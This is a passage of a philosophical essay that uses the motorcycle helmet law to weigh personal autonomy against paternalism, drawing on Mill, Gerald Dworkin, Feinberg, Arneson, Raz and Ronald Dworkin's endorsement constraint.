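# Personal autonomy, paternalism and deference to a person's own preferences

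## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives and values. Paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. The two conflict when a person prefers one thing but another is better by some other standard, such as their health or an expert's idea of the better life. The dispute is over whether respecting someone as self-governing then requires following their preference.

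The usual example is a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. It applies even to a rider who has read the accident figures and knows what a head injury can do, but would still rather ride without a helmet because she likes the wind in her hair. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) puts helmet laws first in its list of paternalistic measures. Riders have objected to these laws for various reasons. *For Your Own Good*, by Andre and Velasquez, reports that 3,000 bikers protested in Los Angeles against a California helmet law, arguing for freedom of choice. One of them was also worried about his spiked hairdo, and some Sikh riders said that a helmet would interfere with the turban that symbolised their faith.

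Three questions are easily confused here. The first is whether the rider's life would go better, for her, with the helmet on. The second is who may decide. Her doctor could be right about the helmet and still have no right to put it on her head. The third is whether the preference is really hers. Suppose she does not care about the wind and rides bareheaded only because her friends would laugh at her otherwise. Making her wear the helmet would still override her choice, but it is less clear that it would override a preference of her own.

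Theories of autonomy mostly concern that last question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides their requirements into two kinds. Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from problems such as systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions cover whether the person can reflect on a desire and endorse it, or identify with it. The hairdo and the turban are both preferences about what is on a person's head, so if they deserve different treatment, it is presumably because of how deeply the person holds each one.

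Any combination of answers is possible. For example, the rider's preference can be wholly her own but bad for her, or borrowed from her friends but good for her, and she may have the right to decide in either case.

### What is good for the rider

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" interchangeably for how well a life goes for the person who lives it, not how morally good the life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the standard division into three kinds of theory: hedonist theories equate welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, and objective list theories name several goods. A coarser division, between subjective and objective theories, matters more for disputes about paternalism. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* overview defines a subjective theory as one on which something is good for you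 only if you have a favourable attitude to it, or would have one under idealised conditions. On an objective theory, some things are good for you whatever your attitude. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* defends a list of five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He tests each candidate by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible except that one has more of it. He adds the candidate to the list if that life seems better for the person living it and none of the other goods explains why.

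The best-known objection to subjective theories uses a man John Rawls imagined in 1971, whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. Hooker thinks that succeeding would not in itself do him any good, though any pleasure he got from it would. Subjectivists can naturally reply that only idealised desires count, roughly those a person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. That reply works well for some cases. In *Welfare*, Heathwood (2010) describes someone who wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is water, when it is sulfuric acid, and who would lose the desire if he knew the facts. But the grass counter would still want to count grass, because in the version in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life*, he already accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless,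 and he makes no logical error. So the subjectivist can either accept that counting grass is a good life for this man, or add requirements to "idealised" until no idealised person would want to count grass. Heathwood suspects that people who add such requirements are really objective list theorists, who decide first what is worth wanting and then describe the ideal person as wanting it. He also points out that a person might develop a taste for caviar and experimental music if better informed, but getting them would be no use to him if he actually hates both.

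Objective theories have the opposite problem, because they can count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. Heathwood gives the example of a carpenter who likes his work, plays softball afterwards, and finds the highest intellectual activity completely hollow. It is hard to believe that his life would go better for him if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake. Nobody who wanted to reward him would give him a good he didn't care about at all.

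Hooker resists this. He describes a woman who never chose a certain relationship and resents it for years, but finally sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life. He holds that the relationship was adding to her welfare all along, while her distress subtracted from it, and that this would have been true even if she had never come to see it. The example is persuasive, but in large part because she changes her mind. If she died still resenting the relationship, she would look much more like the carpenter stuck with his chemistry.

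Neither subjective nor objective theories settle what is good for the motorcyclist. She prefers to ride without a helmet, but she also wants things from the next forty years that a head injury would prevent, so a subjectivist can conclude that wearing one serves her desires better on the whole. An objectivist can side with her, because Hooker's five goods include pleasure and autonomy, and she gets some of each from riding as she likes. Health is not one of the five, though it matters because the other goods depend on it. An answer about her welfare from either kind of theory also leaves open who may decide whether she wears a helmet.

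### What makes an act paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. A person or institution X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does so without Y's consent;
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

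The helmet law clearly meets the interference condition, because it imposes a requirement under threat of a penalty. It also meets the consent condition for any rider who objects. It is harder to tell whether it meets the condition about reasons. Dworkin mentions that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a helmet law on the ground that the legislature may stop people from doing what could make them dependent on public support, or "public charges". He thinks this reasoning very dubious, but a legislator who votes for the law purely to save public money is still not acting paternalistically, whereas one who votes for it to save riders from themselves is. Most legislators presumably have both reasons, and Dworkin wonders whether the "only" in his condition is too strong.

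Dworkin's other test case is a wife who hides her sleeping pills because her husband may be suicidal. She acts for his sake and without his consent. He may not know what she has done, but Dworkin intends the consent condition to cover people who are unaware as well as people who object. It is less clear whether she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, because the pills are hers, and Dworkin leaves that question open. He also describes a father who thinks one of his children is hopeless with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to find a liberty that the father took away.

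In each of these cases, whether the act is paternalistic depends on what the other person was entitled to. If the doctor had prescribed the pills to the husband, hiding them would look much more like interference. If he asked where they were and she lied, that would meet the condition whoever owned them, because Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases. Dworkin concedes that if we have to settle what people have a right to before we can tell whether an act is paternalistic, then "paternalism" is not a purely descriptive word. The conditions also exclude much benevolent influence. A warning label on a cigarette packet exists for the smoker's good, but it isn't paternalism in this sense because it interferes with nobody.

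### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Soft paternalists interfere only when a choice may not be voluntary or informed, while hard paternalists will sometimes override a choice that is both voluntary and informed.

The standard illustration is from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill allows a bystander to seize him and turn him back, and denies that this really infringes his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Dworkin's version adds a language barrier (the man speaks only Japanese). If the man, once he understands, knows about the bridge and means to kill himself, a soft paternalist has to let him go on, but a hard paternalist may still hold him back. Joel Feinberg is associated with the soft view and with a fuller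 doctrine of personal sovereignty. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his early version of the soft view, which allows the state to prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when the state has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is.

Mill permits a bystander to use force to stop someone crossing an unsafe bridge if the fall is certain. If there is only a danger, he thinks nobody but the person can judge whether the motive is worth the risk, so the bystander should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to reflect. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet is a danger of this kind, so on Mill's view we should warn the rider and then let her choose.

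A weak paternalist corrects the means that people choose for their own ends, while a strong paternalist corrects the ends themselves. Dworkin credits Robert Nozick with the example of a man about to jump out of a window. If the man believes that he will float, he is mistaken about a fact, and a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the mistake (if it is one) is about what matters, and only a strong paternalist may restrain him. Authors use these labels differently. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses Mill's bridge under that title, although the bridge is a case of what most people now call soft paternalism.

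The two distinctions are different, as an example from Dworkin's 1972 essay shows. Dworkin admits that he neglects to fasten his seat belt. He weighs the inconvenience as other people do and concludes that he should wear the belt, but he doesn't. A law requiring him to wear it would be weak paternalism, because it would serve ends he already has. It would apparently also be hard paternalism, because he is informed and nobody is pressuring him.

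Another person might know all the statistics and sincerely report that, for him, the nuisance of fastening the belt outweighs the risk. Is he wrong about means or about ends? Dworkin is inclined to call the weighing irrational, at least for a man with ordinary plans and commitments and no taste for danger, mainly because he predicts that after a serious accident the man would admit that the inconvenience "wasn't as bad as all that". But this regret would be poor evidence that he weighed things badly beforehand, because someone in a hospital bed will regret nearly any gamble that put him there, including the reasonable ones. Dworkin also grants that people are much more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values.

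The motorcyclist is informed, nobody is pressuring her, and she understands what the helmet does. She values the feel of the wind more than safety. Defending the helmet law for her own sake therefore requires both hard and strong paternalism.

### Mill's two arguments for leaving people alone

Mill rejects paternalism towards adults absolutely. He argues that power may be used over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". On his view, others may reason with the person, entreat them or even press unwanted advice on them, but may not compel them.

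Mill's supporting arguments are mostly about knowledge. He writes that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, and cares more about how their life goes. Society, he argues, has to act on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders will often misapply even when they are true. The argument he calls strongest is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

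Dworkin lays out Mill's reasoning in steps. Restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it must justify it. The conduct concerns only the person, so harm to others cannot be the justification, which leaves the person's own good. But compulsion either fails to promote that good or does harm that outweighs the benefit, so the person's own good never justifies it. The argument depends on this claim about what compulsion achieves, and Mill's critics attacked it. James Fitzjames Stephen, a fellow utilitarian, objected that Mill had not proved that most adults know their interests so well that compulsion could never help them. H. L. A. Hart thought that Mill had credited the average person with the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are settled and who knows what makes him happy. Mill himself conceded part of this in his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he wrote that people without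 cultivation are poor judges of its value, and that people who bind themselves irrevocably are guessing about interests they have yet to experience.

The argument from knowledge supports only a presumption against interfering with people, but Mill wanted a prohibition. Dworkin explains this by saying that Mill also makes a different argument. In the chapter on individuality, Mill says that if someone has tolerable common sense and experience, their way of laying out their existence is the best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. On this argument, a choice has value that does not depend on how wise it is.

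Mill does not keep the two arguments separate. A few lines after the remark about a person's own mode, he compares a life to a coat or a pair of boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. This is the argument from knowledge again, and it would fail if someone else knew the person well enough to choose a life that suited them.

The difference shows when someone else does know better. Suppose the motorcyclist's brother is a trauma surgeon. He knows the injuries better than she does, has known her all her life, can predict quite accurately how she would feel about needing a wheelchair, and cares what happens to her. Mill says that other people's interest in us is trifling, but he makes an exception for "cases of strong personal attachment". The argument from knowledge gives no reason to leave the decision with her rather than her brother.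 At most, it still supports a general rule that nobody may compel anyone else, which may be better if the law cannot reliably tell people like him from those who only think they know better. But that reason weakens as it gets easier to tell them apart, and it would disappear if someone found a reliable way to do so.

The brother's knowledge, however great, does not weaken the argument from a person's own mode. If part of the value of a way of living lies in her having chosen it herself, one that he picks for her lacks that part, even if he is right.

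The argument isn't a complete ban on paternalism, and its strength depends on how one reads it. If living in one's own way is a part of welfare, as it is on Hooker's list, a large enough gain in other parts could outweigh it. On Dworkin's reading of Mill, coercing a person for their own good denies their status as an independent agent, which wrongs them even if they end up better off, so weighing benefits will not settle the matter.

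Mill would not let a man sell himself into slavery, because the man would be giving up all his future liberty in a single act. Dworkin concludes that paternalism can be acceptable when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restrains, and he suspects that this principle allows more paternalism than Mill would have liked. A permanent brain injury also ends many future choices, but it is much less obvious that this justifies making the rider wear a helmet, since most rides don't end in a brain injury, whereas a slavery contract always takes away the man's liberty.

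### The question in its strict form

"Respect the rider's own preferences" can mean at least three things, and they give different instructions.

It might mean deferring to every preference she has, though taken literally this is impossible, because people's preferences conflict. Suppose she normally wears a helmet and thinks it foolish not to, but this morning she is late and can't find it. She prefers to leave now without it, but she also prefers to be someone who doesn't ride unprotected. Nobody can defer to both. In practice, people who try to defer to every preference end up deferring to whichever one she acts on, her revealed preference, and so they have already chosen which of her preferences to count.

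It might mean deferring only to her considered preferences, those she holds, or would hold, after thinking about her own desires. Stopping her this morning could then be a way of respecting her, but stopping the rider who loves the wind and has thought it through could not. Rawls's grass counter would also get his way if he has thought about it and still wants to count. But somebody else has to work out what her considered preferences are, and that person can always claim that the interference is what she *really* wants. Dworkin warns against this and sees no advantage in disguising what we are doing to people. He cites Isaiah Berlin on "real will" theories, which hold that forcing people to do what they would do if fully rational does not oppose their will.

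Deferring to a person's preferences might also mean deferring to her decisions, whatever preferences lie behind them. On this view, a competent adult's decision about her own affairs deserves respect even if her reasons are silly, borrowed from her friends, or nonexistent. Others don't have to sort through her preferences, but they do have to leave her alone when she is being foolish by her own standards. The view also offers no guidance where she has made no decision.

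Mill can be quoted in support of more than one of these. In his example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, he lets a bystander override the man's decision to cross because the man does not want to fall into the river. Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, Mill writes that others may offer a person advice, and even force it on his attention, but "he himself is the final judge".

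## How an objective theory of welfare can justify overriding a choice

When Mill calls a person "the final judge" of his own affairs, he could mean that nobody may overrule the person, or that the person cannot be wrong. An objective theory of welfare conflicts with the claim that he cannot be wrong, and it takes only a few more assumptions to turn such a theory into an argument for paternalism:

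1. Some things are good for a person whatever she thinks of them.
2. So she can be wrong about what is good for her, even after careful thought.
3. Other people sometimes know better.
4. We have reason to promote other people's good.
5. So when we know better than she does, and interfering would help, we have a reason to override her choice.

Subjectivists who idealise desires accept that people can be mistaken about their own good, but only in ways that knowing the facts would correct. Heathwood's man with the glass of acid, for example, would put it down if he knew the facts. Objectivists can also hold that a fully informed person is mistaken. The motorcyclist knows the risks, but on an objective theory she may still be wrong about how much feeling the wind is worth. Objective theories can therefore support hard and strong paternalism, which is needed to justify applying the helmet law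 to her.

Even if all five steps are correct, they establish only a reason to interfere, not permission to do so. The rider's doctor may have a reason to make her wear a helmet, but he isn't permitted to force it on her. Fletcher (2013) notes in a footnote to *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* that something can be good for you without others being permitted to foist it on you. So the argument needs a further premise, that a strong enough reason to benefit someone also makes it permissible to interfere with her. People who think the right act is always the one with the best outcome can accept this premise with little further argument. People who believe in personal sovereignty, a right to decide one's own affairs whether or not one decides well, can accept all five steps and still reject the premise.

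In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* (2014), Badhwar also argues that a theory of welfare describes what is good for people, but that a theory of ethics is needed to give anyone a reason to promote it. She thinks a sensible ethics would give us reason to be wary of busybodies, and that we can usually help people by supporting them in their own permissible aims. On her view, we can correctly judge that a man's life is going badly because his aims are worthless, but it would normally be presumptuous to tell him so.

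### Arneson against an absolute right

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends hard paternalism, though he once opposed it. He recounts in *Description of Research* that his 1980 paper on Mill tried to read Mill as condemning paternalism absolutely, and that he retreated from that position in later essays. He also gave up his early view that welfare is the satisfaction of well-informed preferences, and adopted an objective-list theory. Xian and Mao (2026), in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, describe the result as a denial of "agent sovereignty", the claim that a person is the final arbiter of her own good. Arneson separates this claim from the question of whether she has a right to run her own life, because she could have that right and still run her life badly.

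Arneson therefore needs another argument to deal with the right against paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he argues that no right is absolute, because every right covers trivial cases as well as serious ones. A man's right to his property extends to his spare shirt button. His right not to be killed protects him even while he is falling from a tall building, when a gunman could deprive him of only a second or two of life. A right against paternalism likewise covers both a seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice in a person's life. In a case of paternalism, the consideration against the right is always the good of the person who holds it. Arneson thinks that insisting on the right is fanaticism when the interference is slight and that person's good is at stake to an enormous extent.

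This is a good argument against an absolute right, but it doesn't show how easily the right can be overridden. Someone could agree that we may push a woman out of the path of a lorry against her will and still think the risk of an ordinary motorcycle ride is far too small to justify compelling her to do anything.

Joel Feinberg, Arneson's opponent, protects a choice only if it is voluntary enough. Arneson thinks this compromise is hard to defend whether we care about people's sovereignty or their good. Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty to a nation's, but a sovereign nation may base its policies on delusions. Nobody thinks that the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop its government from acting on a demonstrably false theory, so it is hard to see why a confused person should lose the protection of sovereignty. If we care about the person's good instead, it is hard to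 see why we should rescue people who harm themselves by mistake but not those who do it knowingly. Feinberg admits that a voluntary choice need not be reasonable. Arneson adds that a lucky person can have an excellent life without choosing very carefully, and that an unlucky person can make many careful choices that all end in disaster.

Feinberg can answer that he never valued voluntary choice as a means to good results. He thinks a choice made in ignorance may not really be the person's own, so stopping it does not oppose her. The example of the lucky and unlucky choosers has no force against that view, but the comparison with nations has some. People often make impulsive or ill-informed choices that are entirely in character, and they resent interference with those as much as with any others.

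### The Pouting Young Adult

Xian and Mao regard the case of the Pouting Young Adult as Arneson's most powerful challenge to Feinberg. Tom, the young adult, has been disappointed, perhaps because he lost a job he wanted, his partner left him, or somebody else adopted the shelter rabbit he had hoped to take home. He wants to end his life to express how he feels. He isn't mentally ill, nobody has deceived him, and he knows that if he lives he will forget the disappointment and carry on. Feinberg's view implies that Tom has a right to end his life and that the criminal law may not be used to stop him. Arneson thinks that something has gone radically wrong with a view that implies this, and most people would probably agree.

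It is less clear what the case proves. A real young man who talked like Tom would very likely be in a crisis, and a soft paternalist could restrain him for as long as it took to find out. Arneson stipulates that Tom is competent and well informed, but this is hard to believe, and people who react strongly to the case may be picturing a young man in crisis instead. Arneson credits Feinberg with not using this doubt to avoid the problem. Feinberg discusses a similar case and calls it the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal.

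Arneson argues that being alive is normally a precious opportunity and that each person has a duty to make something worthwhile of it, for themselves or for others. When someone is dying in great pain, that opportunity shrinks and the duty weakens. So Arneson can permit a dying patient to end her life and deny the same permission to Tom, whereas Feinberg has to treat both choices alike if both are voluntary. Enforcing the duty would not be paternalism if it were owed only to other people, so Arneson imagines Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, with nobody else to benefit. He thinks even Crusoe may not throw his life away for a frivolous reason.

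If Tom has such a duty, it is easier to argue that others may stop him, but the duty alone does not show that they may. People often have a right to do things that they have a duty not to do. A man may have a duty to visit his lonely mother, but nobody may drag him to her house. Arneson partly allows for this by making the duty vague and reserving coercion for people who fail in it egregiously. Tom would meet that condition, but the motorcyclist probably would not, because a person can make a great deal of her life without ever wearing a helmet.

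Another of Arneson's examples, much closer to the helmet law, is laws that require people who walk in the woods during the hunting season to wear bright red. Arneson sketches how Feinberg would defend such a law without paternalism, on the grounds that some walkers would not think of the danger, injured walkers would need publicly funded treatment, and a hunter who shot someone would suffer from having done it. Arneson then removes these reasons by supposing that every walker knows the risk, that anyone without red clothing has to buy insurance, and that the hunters are careful and would feel no guilt about an accident. He still finds the law obviously sensible, for the walkers' own sake.

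Many people will share that judgement, but the example makes it easy because wearing a red jacket is hardly a burden. Arneson has to imagine a culture of flamboyant risk-taking among young walkers to find anyone who would refuse. The Sikh riders who objected to California's helmet law had a much better reason than these walkers.

### People who choose badly

Arneson also argues that a ban on paternalism is unfair, and that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". People differ in how well they choose, and much of the difference comes from their genes and upbringing, for which they deserve neither credit nor blame. Poor choosers, who tend to have worse lives overall, could gain a lot from paternalistic laws, while a perfect chooser would gain almost nothing because she would have picked the best option anyway.

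The unfairness matters most to prioritarians, who think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose a law takes 1 unit of welfare from each of nine good choosers, through nuisance and lost choice, and gives one bad chooser 8 units. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the law does more harm than good, because the total loss is 9 units and the gain is 8. But if the bad chooser is so badly off that his gains count double, they come to 16, and the law is worth having.

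This argument depends on the people who choose badly being largely the same people who are badly off and who do what paternalistic laws forbid. Many people have bad lives because all their options were bad, and forbidding one of those options may leave them even worse off. The motorcyclist may choose very well but care about something that legislators don't. Most legislators have also had lives that went fairly well, so paternalistic laws could easily have a class bias of their own.

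Xian and Mao report that Arneson thinks a government would do some harm by restricting only bad choosers, because publicly singling them out makes them feel inferior and less able to run their lives. A law that applies to everyone, such as a helmet law, avoids this insult by restricting good choosers too. Arneson accepts that laws are blunt in any case, and that officials may be corrupt or incompetent. He thinks hard paternalism is defensible in principle and sometimes required, which is compatible with thinking that much actual paternalism is a bad idea.

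### Autonomy as one of the goods

An objectivist who wants to limit interference can reply that autonomy is one of the things that make a life go well. Arneson calls it "a key component" of a person's good and says that a life spent being ordered about by others will not be good. Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law* (2003), describes including autonomy among these goods as a built-in safeguard against excessive interference.

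Suppose, using invented numbers, a helmet law increases a rider's welfare by 10 units by protecting her health and reduces it by 4 because compelling her diminishes her autonomy. The law is good for her overall, by 6 units. Now suppose the legislature bans motorcycles altogether, and she has built her life around riding. If the gain in health is still 10 but the loss in autonomy is 12, the ban leaves her 2 units worse off, and a paternalist who cares only about her welfare has to oppose it.

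Autonomy limits some paternalistic interferences much more than others. Lewinsohn-Zamir cites Thomas Hurka, who suggests that the value of autonomy may rule out forcing people into the single best activity but not forbidding one of the worst. Forbidding one option out of a hundred usually takes away very little autonomy, while prescribing one takes away nearly all of it.

But autonomy does not rule out interference that gains a person more in other goods. If motorcycles were more dangerous, and the ban gained the rider 15 units of health but lost her 12 of autonomy, she would be 3 units better off under it. An objectivist could avoid this result by holding that no life below a certain level of autonomy can be good overall, whatever else it contains. Arneson is inclined to reject such thresholds for any good on the list.

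Autonomy can also be a reason to interfere, as future liberty is in Mill's case of the man who sells himself into slavery. If we should increase the amount of autonomy people have, then a helmet law that reduces a rider's autonomy somewhat today may preserve far more of it later by preventing a brain injury. Someone who believes in a right to autonomy need not accept this argument, because a right can forbid us to coerce her now even if coercion would leave her freer in the long run. Feinberg takes this position and holds that the present self has authority over the interests of the future one.

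The reply faces two further difficulties. First, some objectivists leave autonomy off the list. Fletcher proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and anyone who agrees with him would have to find the limit on interference elsewhere. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, treats autonomy as part of welfare, but notes that one could also see it as an ideal of personal excellence that is good without being good for the person who achieves it. Second, even if autonomy is on the list, somebody has to decide that losing some of it under the helmet law reduces the rider's welfare by 4 units and not 12. Arneson describes how to weight different goods as a big open question. The rider could block nearly any interference if she set the weights, by saying that her autonomy matters enormously to her. But a legislature that sets them is overriding her judgement about autonomy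 as well as about helmets.

### Whether autonomy brings endorsement back in

Xian and Mao argue in the journal *Philosophies* that Arneson is not entitled to use autonomy to restrain paternalism. In his work on welfare, Arneson argues that something can be good for a person even if she does not want, enjoy or approve of it. His example is a woman who writes an excellent poem and thinks it worthless because she has accepted a silly theory of art. But he defines an autonomous person as one who "pursues and achieves goals that she adopts for herself after reflective scrutiny". On that definition, nobody can have autonomy without reflecting on her goals and endorsing them. Xian and Mao conclude that his restraint on paternalism relies on the person's own endorsement, which he had said was unnecessary for something to be good for her.

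Xian and Mao consider Arneson's possible reply that autonomy is one good among several and that other goods can outweigh it. The view he rejected, by contrast, makes endorsement a condition on every good, so that knowledge or friendship would be worth nothing to a person who did not endorse it. Xian and Mao think this difference is merely formal. A person can have knowledge or health without taking any reflective attitude to it, they say, and if autonomy is weighty enough to restrain the state, the state always has to consider what the person endorses.

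Arneson's answer seems better than they allow. He denied that a person must approve of a good to benefit from it, which is compatible with some goods being partly made of attitudes. Fletcher points out that positive attitudes are part of what friendship is, so someone without them has no friendship to benefit from, but an objective theory can still hold that friendship is good for her whatever she thinks of having friends. Autonomy can work the same way. Imagine a woman who examines her goals carefully and adopts them, but believes it would have been just as good if a guru had picked them for her. She is autonomous by Arneson's definition, and he can say that she benefits from her autonomy although she sees no value in it.

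Xian and Mao also object to how Arneson distinguishes Tom from the dying patient. Life is on the list for both of them, so they think he can explain the difference only by judging what life is worth from the standpoint of a reasonable person in each situation. But the value of a good to someone can depend on her circumstances without depending on her opinion, just as a drug may help one patient and harm another whatever either thinks of it. The dying patient has little left to gain from living longer, while Tom has a great deal.

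Their stronger objection is that the list sets no principled limit on interference. In the previous calculation, a bigger benefit always added to the case for interfering. They respond by denying that a good benefits a person who would rationally reject it, so her welfare depends partly on her considered attitude.

Joseph Raz also treats autonomy as an objective good, but his account avoids Xian and Mao's main objection. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he sets out three requirements for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Xian and Mao stress that none of these is an attitude to one's own goals. Someone who drifted into her father's trade without ever asking whether she wanted it could meet all three, if she had the mental ability to do something else, real alternatives, and nobody forcing or manipulating her. She would not meet Arneson's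 definition, because she never scrutinised the goal.

An outsider can also tell more easily whether Raz's requirements hold. A government can find out whether people have schooling and a choice of jobs without asking what they think of their lives. Raz approves of paternalistic measures that only create the conditions for autonomy. The helmet law might qualify, since a brain injury removes the mental abilities that autonomy requires. But the law also uses a threat to make the rider comply, which reduces her independence at least a little.

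Raz further holds that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good, and that bad options add nothing to its value. If that is right, losing a worthless option does no harm in itself, and the sum becomes 10 minus whatever harm the coercion does. *The Morality of Freedom* has been influential on this point, but *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds both claims too strong. According to Lewinsohn-Zamir, Raz lets governments discourage worthless options but not use the criminal law against immoral conduct that has no victim.

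### Many good lives, and the charge of elitism

Lewinsohn-Zamir argues that an objective theory of welfare can leave room for many ways of living, although critics often imagine that such theories allow only one. Her theory lists five goods: autonomy and liberty, understanding, accomplishment, deep social relationships, and enjoyment. People can combine these in different proportions, and each can take many forms. One person may find accomplishment in scholarly research, another in farming, and a third in community work.

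She also distinguishes judging that a life is going badly from deciding to do something about it. She thinks individuals should usually be free to pursue trivial aims, but the state may use an objective standard when deciding what to spend money on. For example, it can fund schools and subsidise the arts, which promotes people's good without overriding anyone's choice. Justifying such policies therefore doesn't require the premise that a reason to benefit someone is a permission to interfere with her.

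However, legal scholar Lewinsohn-Zamir's theory does allow some coercion. She argues that because some kinds of property matter more to welfare than others, the law may sometimes forbid owners to give them up, even voluntarily. Her main example is the property that bankruptcy law exempts. The law stops owners from signing such property away, partly for their own good, even if they would rather be free to do so.

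Some people call objective theories elitist because they think the lists favour the lives of educated people, and some lists do. Aristotle thought that the philosopher had the best life and that nobody would freely choose a life of manual labour. Badhwar accepts the criticism of any list on which welfare requires a high degree of intellectual or cultural achievement. She quotes a 1999 passage in which Arneson names significant achievement in art, culture or systematic science among the things that make a life better. He does not say that a life without them is bad, and he also mentions pleasure, love and interesting work, but a scholar still has more ways to meet his criteria than Heathwood's contented carpenter. Lewinsohn-Zamir's list is more inclusive, because good carpentry could count as accomplishment. However, she describes a life of gambling as wasted, which a professional poker player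 might reasonably dispute.

A theory of welfare is not elitist merely because it lists a good that some people find harder to get. Badhwar observes that people are also born with different capacities for happiness, and nobody takes this as a reason to leave happiness out of welfare.

Other critics worry about who gets to decide. L. W. Sumner, whom Badhwar quotes, asks whether it will be "the enlightened elite" or philosopher kings. Fletcher replies to this kind of worry that a list is only an account of what contributes to welfare, and that every theory of welfare leaves open what to do about people who don't care for the things it includes. Badhwar answers that anyone who knows the right standards can apply them. Both answers are fair as long as people only form opinions. But justifying paternalism requires someone who knows better than the rider and also has power over her, so it matters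 a great deal who that person is and how they got that power.

The flexibility of Lewinsohn-Zamir's list makes it less elitist, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to know better than a person what is good for her. If people can combine the goods in many proportions, an outsider who sees a woman with few friends and a great deal of work cannot tell from the list that she has the proportions wrong. He would have to know what her work and her friends are like, and probably what she is like. He needs to know much less about her to see that a severe brain injury would be bad for her, because it would spoil nearly any combination of the goods. An objective theory therefore supports a helmet law much better than it supports a law about careers or marriage. The Sikh riders are still a hard case, because the helmet law also affects their religious practice.

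## Ronald Dworkin's argument that a good must be endorsed to count

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher unrelated to Gerald Dworkin, accepted most of the argument from an objective theory of welfare to paternalism. He agreed that people can be wrong about what makes their lives good, even after careful thought, but denied that overriding their choices would help them. In "Liberal Community" (1989) and "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), he argued that nothing makes a person's life go better unless that person endorses it, a claim now called the endorsement constraint. If he is right, we can object to a government that tries to force a better life on people without appealing to a right against paternalism, because the policy won't improve their lives as intended.

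### Volitional and critical interests

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. A person has a volitional interest in getting whatever she wants, simply because she wants it. She has a critical interest in what she *ought* to want, because her life would be worse without it. Dworkin wrote that he wanted to sail well, but didn't think his life would have been worse if he had never taken an interest in boats. He also wanted to be close to his children, and he thought a life in which he didn't care about this would have been worse.

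Volitional paternalism makes people do things that serve wants they already have. A seat belt law does this for people who want to avoid dying in a car crash. Dworkin's argument opposes critical paternalism, which tries to give people a better life than the one they think good. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, compares this distinction to the one between soft and hard paternalism. It seems closer to the distinction between weak and strong paternalism, since it depends on whether the interference serves the person's own ends.

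*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994) argues that Dworkin's distinction is ambiguous. A state can justify closing an unsafe ski run by saying that skiers want to survive as well as enjoy themselves. But it could equally justify banning immoral ways of life by saying that anyone looking for the best way of life wants a good one. Dworkin can block this second argument only by refusing to count a wish as general as "to live well, whatever that involves".

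### The additive and constitutive views

On what Dworkin calls the additive view, the parts of a person's life have value whatever she thinks of them, and her endorsement adds more. On the constitutive view, which he prefers, a part of her life adds nothing in itself until she endorses it. His example is a misanthrope who is loved but thinks the love worthless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being loved is worth 10 units to someone who values it, and that 2 of those come from valuing it. The misanthrope then gets 8 units on the additive view and none on the constitutive view.

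Dworkin thought the additive view could not explain why a good life is good *for the person living it*. If the constitutive view is correct, the case against critical paternalism goes as follows:

1. A critical paternalist forces something on a person because it will make her life better, though she sees no value in it.
2. Nothing makes a life better in itself unless the person living it endorses it.
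3. She doesn't endorse what she has been forced to do.
4. So it doesn't make her life better in itself.
5. So the paternalist has failed to do what justified the force, and has also taken away whatever she would have done instead.

Endorsement is necessary on this view, but not sufficient. Rawls's grass counter endorses counting grass, but Dworkin can still say that the man is wasting his life. Dworkin can add that making him study mathematics wouldn't improve his life if he still thought mathematics was pointless. This combination is attractive because it lets us criticise how people live without implying that we should make them change.

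### Impact and challenge

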